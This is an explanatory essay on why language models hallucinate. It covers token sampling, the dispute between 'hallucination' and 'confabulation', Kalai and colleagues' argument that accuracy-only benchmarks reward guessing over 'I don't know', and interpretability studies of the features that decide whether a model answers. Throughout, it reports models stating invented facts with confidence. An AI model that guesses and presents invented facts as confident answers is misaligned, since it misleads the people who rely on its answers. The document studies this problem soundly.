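# Judgement and Confabulation in Language Models and in People

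## What judgement, hallucination and confabulation mean, and how a language model writes

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, summarise documents or write software. The models also produce false statements, sometimes about books, court rulings or medical findings that do not exist. Computer scientists call these statements hallucinations. Psychiatrists use an older word, confabulation, for the false stories that some patients tell without meaning to deceive. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a system that produces such statements judges anything.

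A language model writes correct and invented answers by the same process, and the prose of the two looks alike. *Black Box Warning* (2023), a paper by infectious-disease clinicians, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The model gave a detailed, well-organised list that included starting antiretroviral drugs at once, although a randomised trial had shown that this raises mortality compared with waiting. A specialist would catch the error, but nothing in the wording would alert anyone else. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and its replacements make fewer such mistakes, but most of them still write in the same way.

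### How a model produces text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. In practice, the units are tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Developers usually build the list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) applies this method to the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so the method replaces it with "d", giving "dcddc". It then replaces "dc" with "e", giving "ede". On English text, the method produces tens of thousands of tokens or more, and most common words become single tokens.

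The model's network turns the tokens of the context into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the next step with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four. For "all" this gives 3.32 divided by 7.49, or 0.44. "The" gets 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

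A program could always choose the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. The same context would then always produce the same text, which is usually dull and repetitive. Most systems instead pick a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" comes up about 44 times in a hundred and "that" about 8 times. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities, because the program divides every score by it before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words nearly equally likely. The program then adds the chosen token to the context, the network computes new probabilities, and the process repeats.

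A language model answers a question by the same operation. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the token "Charles" has a high probability, because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers and a great deal about Darwin. Once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" becomes likely. If the question is about the author of an obscure pamphlet, the network still assigns a probability to every token, though the probability may be spread thinly over hundreds of surnames, and the sampler still draws one. In both cases the reader sees a name but not how the probability was spread.

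In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical explanation of why models invent things, which applies to any model that fits the distribution of a body of text, in whatever order it writes. They reject the idea that the cause is writing one token at a time, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Baptista and colleagues describe an emerging alternative, the diffusion model, which refines a whole block of text at once. If Kalai and colleagues are right, switching to diffusion models would not by itself stop the errors.

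### Ending a text and not knowing the answer

The loop ends when the sampler draws the one token in the vocabulary that marks the end of a response. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that this token's probability is the chance that a text consists of exactly the string written so far, given that it begins with that string. If 1,000 texts begin with a certain sentence and 300 of them end right after it, a model that matched those texts would give the end token a probability of 0.3 at that point. This probability reflects where texts end, so it can be as high after a false sentence as after a true one. In experiments on older and smaller networks, *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) found that training a network to predict the end token led it to track how long the text already was.

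"I don't know", by contrast, is an answer. The model has to produce it token by token, and it competes for probability with every name or date that could appear in its place. A model may therefore stop after an invented date, or write "I don't know" and keep going. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from data that developers use to train assistants, in which the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The response starts with an admission of ignorance and continues with the claim that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies.

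### What training rewards

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each successive token of an enormous collection of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next tokens more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With the four-word vocabulary above, the penalty is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". False sentences count as much as true ones, so a model learns facts only to the extent that they help it predict text. They help a good deal. For example, it is hard to complete "The square root of 4 is" without some arithmetic.

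A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always help the user. When users asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people or another model pick the better one, and adjust the weights to make the preferred response more probable.

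The result depends heavily on which responses the pickers prefer. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the prompt is a question about what malaria is. The chosen response quotes a health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." The preference is sensible because the answer is easy to find, but it lowers the probability of an admission of ignorance, and only other examples can teach the model when to make one. The pickers also chose the muddled reply about ketchup over a plain "Yes."

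Another kind of post-training rewards correct solutions to problems that a program can check, such as sums, and teaches models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares two responses to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained, line by line, how a white cube could count as dark. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "coffee bean".

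The loop is the same in both, but the candidates are now in the context, so later tokens can depend on how well each one fits. The written steps are not always good. In the coffee-bean response, the sentence just before the right answer favours the pencil and the candle and makes little sense.

### Three senses of judgement

The meningitis patient's doctor must decide when to start the antiretroviral drugs. Judgement here means a verdict, a decision that suits the particular case, and the right verdict may be that one does not know enough to decide. This sense of the word is not limited to people. Jurafsky and Martin describe LLM-as-a-judge, in which a model scores a text or picks the better of two, and developers compare a sample of its verdicts with those of human experts.

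A doctor who has never treated this infection may also recognise this and telephone someone who has. People call that good judgement too, because the doctor knows the limits of his or her knowledge. Skill at reaching correct verdicts does not guarantee this ability, since a doctor who is right nine times in ten may be just as sure of the one wrong diagnosis. Kalai and colleagues propose testing for it in models with exam instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, say 75%, and otherwise to say that it does not know.

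Judgement also has a more demanding sense, which requires someone to be committed to getting the matter right and answerable for the outcome. A doctor, for example, cares whether the patient lives and may be sued for malpractice if the patient dies. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) had a similar sense in mind in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* when they wrote that judgements in medical care require empathy, embodiment and a weighing of values, which only humans could provide for now. They assert this without demonstrating it. A benchmark could hardly settle the question, because the claim is about what goes into a verdict, not how often the verdict is correct.

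In much of the debate over whether models judge, people arguably switch between these meanings. If a model grades essays as well as teachers do, that is evidence that its verdicts are good. It is weak evidence that the model would abstain when it should, and no evidence that it has any stake in the grades.

### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model makes without signalling doubt. Researchers define the term in different ways. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response". Other authors count anything that departs from a source document, or any error of logic, as a hallucination.

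*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% of them defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a small survey of 24 first authors, 23 thought that researchers should keep hallucination apart from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that they had done so in their own work. The distinction matters for any published error rate, because the answer "I am not sure, but maybe 1912" may get the same mark as "1912".

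Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Kim and colleagues group it with hedged answers, and they call a response confident if its wording expresses no uncertainty. A response can be confident in this sense even when the model gave its words low probabilities.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the average forecast should equal the share of days on which it rains. Under a stricter standard, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and states 90% confidence in half of its answers and 60% in the rest. If 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second are right, it meets both standards. If 75 are right in each hundred, its average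 confidence of 75% still equals its average accuracy, but it fails the stricter standard because its answers at 90% confidence are right no more often than those at 60%.

A well-calibrated model can still invent answers. Suppose a model gives each of ten surnames a 10% probability of being that of the obscure pamphlet's author, and such guesses are right one time in ten. The model is well calibrated, but if it prints one of the names without comment, it will be wrong nine times in ten. Post-training can also make calibration worse. A chart from OpenAI that Kalai and colleagues reprint shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training.

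### The dispute over the words

Researchers who sharpened blurred pictures were the first to use "hallucination" for generative models, and they used it in a positive sense. According to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (2025), the word described a program's ability to add facial detail that the low-resolution original lacked. It came to mean a fault when language models spread.

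Smith and colleagues, writing as clinicians, object to saying that language models hallucinate. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Using the word for a language model suggests that the model perceives something, and is therefore conscious, when it has only made something up. They prefer "confabulation", which means producing incorrect details without recognising that they are incorrect, but they concede that fewer people know the term.

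The psychiatry researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about text. They keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke when a recording contains only noise or silence. They say even these errors resemble human hallucinations in behaviour, not in mechanism.

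There is a strong case against the term "hallucination", but the case for "confabulation" is weaker, partly because Smith and colleagues tie it to a doubtful explanation of why models produce false details. They suggest that the variability of a model's output is probably the cause. But greedy decoding removes that variability, and a model using it can still give the same wrong answer every time.

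Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the term is kinder to people with mental illness, and that healthy people confabulate too when they reconstruct a memory. They also interpret confabulation as a storytelling impulse that may be useful. To test this, they used a program to score how story-like the responses were in three collections of dialogue. Hallucinated responses scored higher on average than the others in all three (0.620 against 0.518, 0.658 against 0.561 and 0.655 against 0.638). The evidence about models is weaker than it looks, because people wrote the responses in the collection with the widest gap. The gap was only 0.017 in the one collection whose hallucinations all came from a chatbot.

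Bortolotti's account of confabulation in *Stranger than Fiction* (2017) raises a further difficulty, although it does not discuss machines. On this account, people confabulate when they tell a story that the relevant evidence does not support and believe it themselves. One example is Henry, a man with frontal brain damage, who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for thirty years. When asked how he then had four children, he said they were adopted. He believed this, although it was not true.

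Bortolotti also quotes a definition on which a person confabulates when they answer a question whose answer they cannot access, with no intent to deceive, instead of saying "I don't know". Models easily fit the description of the behaviour, but nobody has shown that they are sincere, which would require them to believe something. The term "confabulation" therefore suggests that a model has beliefs, though it avoids suggesting that the model perceives.

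Researchers have not settled on a replacement for "hallucination" either. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% preferred "fabrication", but many people take that word to imply an intent to deceive, which "confabulation" rules out. Computer scientists have also given "confabulation" two conflicting technical meanings. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as a random seed. Kim and colleagues use it for wrong answers that no rewording of the question corrects.

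## A researcher's birthday: why models guess instead of saying they do not know

In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Kalai's birthday. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. On three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. These are arbitrary errors, meaning wrong answers that change when someone repeats the question.

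Models also gave wrong answers when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama each gave a different title, and none gave the right year. ChatGPT named the right university, but DeepSeek said Harvard and Llama said MIT.

A person who did not know the birthday could have said so, as the prompt invited. Kalai and colleagues trace the model's failure to do this to both stages of training. Pretraining leads a model to produce dates without evidence, and the tests that developers later use to compare models reward guessing. A peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments with newer models. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

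### Recognising a true statement and producing one

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model, which imitates text, would make false statements even if every sentence in its training data were true. Their proof links producing valid statements to sorting valid statements from errors.

Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors, drawn at random from all the plausible errors there are. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues count the model as marking a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

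err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model produces is an error, err_iiv is the share of test items that the model sorts wrongly (iiv stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures how far the model departs from its training text. It is the difference between the share of the model's own statements that pass the 1/|E| threshold and the share of real statements that pass it. If these are 72% and 70%, δ is 0.02.

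For birthdays, each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. If the model sorts 10% of the test items wrongly and δ is 0.02, at least 17% of its statements about birthdays will be errors.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half the test. They are all equally likely, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model marks an error as valid only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces the error more than twice as often as the test contains it.

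The model can also misclassify a true statement as invalid by giving it too little probability. A model with a small δ gives the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. The true statements among them can receive at most 1/|E| each, which adds up to only a little, so the rest goes to errors.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the statements above the threshold had too much probability in total, scaling them all down by the same factor would reduce the training penalty, so training would make that change. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its δ is large because its answers are nothing like the text it learned from.

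When valid statements are easy to recognise, err_iiv can be small, and the theorem then sets only a low minimum for errors. Spelling, for example, follows consistent patterns, and large models rarely misspell words. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two ways of labelling photographs of pets. With enough photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", a program can learn to tell the animals apart. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, no program, however advanced, could learn to predict them.

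### What a single mention implies

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model should then hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. They call the share of statements that appear only once the singleton rate.

In the proof, the errors come from people whose birthdays the data never mention. The proof uses the birthdays mentioned only once, which the model may have memorised, to estimate how often people missing from the data will come up. Alan Turing devised the method. If someone removes one birthday statement at random from the data, one time in five the remaining statements will not cover the person it concerns. A new question from the same source should therefore concern an unfamiliar person about one time in five.

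Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training data would not solve this. A model with a small δ gives a date about as often as the training text does. For an unfamiliar person, it can only spread that probability over 365 dates, so nearly all of it falls on wrong dates.

The full theorem has correction terms. If s is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

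err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 0.2 and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 18% with a hundred million examples but only 8% with a million, so the 20% figure holds only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is close to the best possible, because an algorithm exists that keeps δ at zero and errs on barely more than 20% of the questions.

The theorem assumes that every statement in the training data is true and that each fact can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the correct dates are random and unrelated to one another, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Real data contain mistakes, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further. They report that a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the predicted relationship between facts mentioned only once and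 hallucination.

The singleton rate does not explain every invented fact. Kalai and colleagues point out that books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in the references of other works, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have been a prominent source of invented references. Their explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

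A poor representation can also cause errors about facts that anyone can check. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". A model may receive this word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several writers have argued that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues cite a paper by Xu and colleagues and articles in *Nature* and *Scientific American*, and reply that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It never hallucinates, because it responds "I don't know" to anything it can't answer with these. This is consistent with the theorem because the program's δ is large.

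The *Nature* version adds that a good assistant should therefore be poorly calibrated. Calibration here means only that the model's output resembles its training text. If an assistant declines whenever it is unsure, its output will not resemble that text, but it may still be right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident.

The counterexample shows that hallucination is logically avoidable, but a program that answers only a fixed list of questions is not much use. Kalai and colleagues also describe a trade-off found in theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and colleagues. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

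An assistant that can abstain may answer a narrower range of questions. How much narrower depends on how well it can tell which answers it knows, and researchers have found signals inside models that help predict whether they know an answer. Some questions, such as what a well-encrypted message says, are in practice impossible for any computer to answer, but "I don't know" is a valid response to those too.

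Knowing when to abstain can be easier for a less capable model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can therefore decline every question in that language. A model that knows some Māori has to work out which questions it can answer.

### What a guess is worth

Developers already have methods that reduce hallucination after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks discourages developers from using these methods. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".

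Suppose a model has an answer that is 10% likely to be right. Its expected score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.1, if it gives the answer, and zero if it says "I don't know". Guessing has a higher expected score whenever the answer has any chance of being right, even if it is a birthday picked at random, which has one chance in 365.

They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, where t is the confidence below which the model should decline. If t is 0.75, an error loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2.) The 10% guess now has an expected score of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6, so declining, which scores zero, is far better. An answer that is 75% likely to be right has an expected score of zero, and one that is 90% likely has an expected score of 0.6.

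Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, as in several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Students also learn outside school that they will soon be embarrassed if they bluff, for example by making up people's birthdays. Developers, by contrast, compare models mainly by exams, and Kalai and colleagues describe the models as always being in test-taking mode.

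They examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains hallucinations. A model that admits it does not know could therefore score lower than one that invents an answer.

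### Two OpenAI models on the same questions

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president. In 2025 OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The table shows these results per hundred questions, along with what each model would have scored if each error had subtracted 1 or 3 points.

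| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 or 3, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

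When Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison, the small GPT-5 model declined 63.2% of the questions and answered 16.0% correctly. They then told both models to make their best guess, because only correct answers would earn credit. The GPT-5 model now declined only 1.5% and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

The new instruction led the GPT-5 model to answer about 62 more questions in every hundred, but it got only about 6 more right. Its guesses on the questions it had earlier declined were right less than one time in ten, so most of those abstentions were sensible. This is some evidence of judgement, in the sense of knowing one's limits, but that judgement was imperfect, because the model answered 20.8% of the questions wrongly even when it was free to decline.

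Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rule affects how useful a remedy looks. They used four models that were at or near the frontier when released: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and replied "I don't know" if they did not.

This check reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy in all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the check. But with a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 28 points per hundred questions.

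The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the prompt, a method they call an open rubric. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 without the check scored 18 instead of 5, so stating the rule was enough to make it more careful. All four models were still overconfident, and their scores without the check were negative at penalties of 3 and 9.

With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score, even when errors carried no penalty. The no-penalty result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers changed the check for that case. When the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of declining to answer.

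### Limits of the proposed remedy

People who use chatbots rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, so ordinary questions without a stated rubric are more realistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A suitable confidence threshold also depends on the subject. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift, and overstating that limit is worse than understating it. Their scoring also does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912".

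Giving a model access to a search engine reduces hallucination, but a search cannot find a birthday that nobody has published, and a benchmark without penalties for wrong answers still rewards a guess when the search fails. Models also don't always make good use of what they find. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search gave incorrect information in about 30% of cases on the HalluHard benchmark.

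The causal claim is probably the weakest part of the argument. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but influence which data, methods and models developers choose. This is plausible, and their experiment shows that accuracy scores would count against a useful remedy. But the experiment does not show how much of the hallucination in any released model is due to these choices, or how much would disappear if the leading benchmarks changed their rules.

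### Abstention in current models

One widely used benchmark, AA-Omniscience, does penalise errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, introduced it in November 2025. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience*, the original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. An error therefore subtracts 1 point, and a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

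Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which newspapers often quote without its definition. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but does not measure how many questions the model answers correctly.

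An accurate model can therefore have a high hallucination rate. According to Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model so far in spring 2026, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to 37% of the whole test.

A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more. Suppose it answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%.

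Something like this seems to have happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributed to the model answering more often when it was uncertain. But its net score rose by 7 points. Together, these changes imply that right answers rose by roughly ten percentage points and wrong ones by roughly three.

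At the other extreme, a model can have a low rate without knowing much, because one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026 the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original benchmark, at 1%.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. At the start of November, two Google models had the lowest hallucination rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, followed by Command A+ at 14%. Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of all questions correctly, the most of any model.

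Those figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, the top three models in the overall ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (18 November 2026).

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cited the same benchmark but probably gave the figure for the wrong model. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 11% for Carbon, and 4.2% fits the rate it lists for Argon. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply that it answered about 4.6% of all the questions wrongly, which is close to 4.2% but is a different measure.

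Per hundred questions, Carbon gave about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, while Fable 5.1 gave about 68 right and 22 wrong. Fable 5.1 scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Carbon leads by 8 points with a 1-point penalty for each. With a 3-point penalty, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a pharmacist might reasonably choose differently from someone brainstorming quiz questions.

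Models have improved a good deal on this benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero when it began. Carbon later scored 54 on a harder set of questions. Some of the improvement came quickly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported in February 2026 that the model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below that of Gemini 3 Pro. This supports the view that pretraining does not determine how often an assistant guesses. But developers have not all moved in the same direction. Two months later, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%.

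Kalai and colleagues wanted the main leaderboards to penalise guessing, and at least one now does. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. But a model's hallucination rate rises even when it replaces a refusal with a right answer. If a model with Fable 5.1's results learned the answers to 1% of the test's questions, all of which it had previously declined, it would gain about 0.10 points on the index for accuracy and lose about 0.11 for hallucination.

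## A familiar name and an unknown one: what inside a model decides whether it answers

When the small GPT-5 model was free to decline SimpleQA questions, it declined most of those it would have got wrong. Something in the network must have differed between the questions it declined and the ones it answered. Researchers at Anthropic looked for such a difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, by asking it about two men called Michael.

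### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue. Haiku wrote "Pickleball", the kind of guess that pretraining encourages. When they asked the question in chat format, Haiku apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. It answered "Basketball" when they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays.

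To trace the difference, the researchers built a more readable copy of part of the network. A single unit in a network usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so its activity is hard to interpret. The copy replaces these units with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers label a feature by reading passages on which it is active, and can then trace which features raise or lower the activity of others as the model produces the first word of a reply.

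On the Batkin question, sport features pushed Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to reply. Features that respond to the chat format switch them on whatever the question is about, so Haiku declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to the effect, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

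The Jordan question activates features specific to Michael Jordan. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The push towards "Basketball" is then stronger, so the model gives that answer.

The researchers tested this account by changing the activity of features in Haiku. When they raised the known-answer features during the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they lowered those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But raising the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, which did not fit the account.

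The changes also had to be large compared with the features' original activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes.

### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

The same mechanism may explain some hallucinations. The researchers asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field by other people. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, Haiku said it could not confidently name one.

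None of the known-answer features were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. On this account, Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the apology, and it then gave a plausible title because it had no correct one to give. Haiku hallucinated when the researchers raised the known-answer features for Batson, and declined to answer when they lowered them far enough for Karpathy.

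The Karpathy test is weaker evidence than it looks, because lowering the same features also made Haiku hesitate about Jordan, whose sport it could name. The test shows which features allowed the false answer, but not whether another part of the network distinguished a missing fact from a stored one.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues studied this kind of error on a larger scale in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). In their example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear near each other in training text, and the association that gives the right answer to some questions about him leads to the wrong answer here.

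The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the route by which information about the subject reaches the answer, and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. They counted 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others, which are more like guesses about an unfamiliar subject. Associated errors made up about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects and about 29% on the most popular.

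They then trained detectors to tell right answers from wrong ones and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A detector that read the network's final internal state scored 0.93 on the guesses but only 0.69 on the associated errors. The probability the model assigned to its answer scored 0.86 on the guesses but 0.49, no better than chance, on the associated errors.

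Training the model to decline had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained it on examples of guesses, it declined 82% of new questions that led to guesses, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. That was close to the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

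Associated errors resemble right answers partly because of how the researchers sorted them, but other measurements of the network, which they did not use for sorting, showed the same resemblance. The results lend some support to the philosophical claim that nothing inside a model separates true text from false, at least for errors about familiar subjects.

### Known and unknown names in other models

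Anthropic's findings support those of an earlier study of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested these models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the rest.

They then looked for features that were active on one group of names and inactive on the other. A feature active on 90% of known films and 10% of unknown ones, for example, scores 0.8 for films. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four subjects, which ruled out features that respond only to famous athletes. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, the best unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

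Adding more of the unknown-name feature to the chat version of the model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It even declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made the model invent a fact about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Without that addition, the model declined to answer the question about him.

Ferrando and colleagues found both features in the pretrained model, before any training to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to reuse a distinction that pretraining produced. The distinction may also affect recall, because adding the unknown-name feature weakened the step in which the network retrieves facts about a name.

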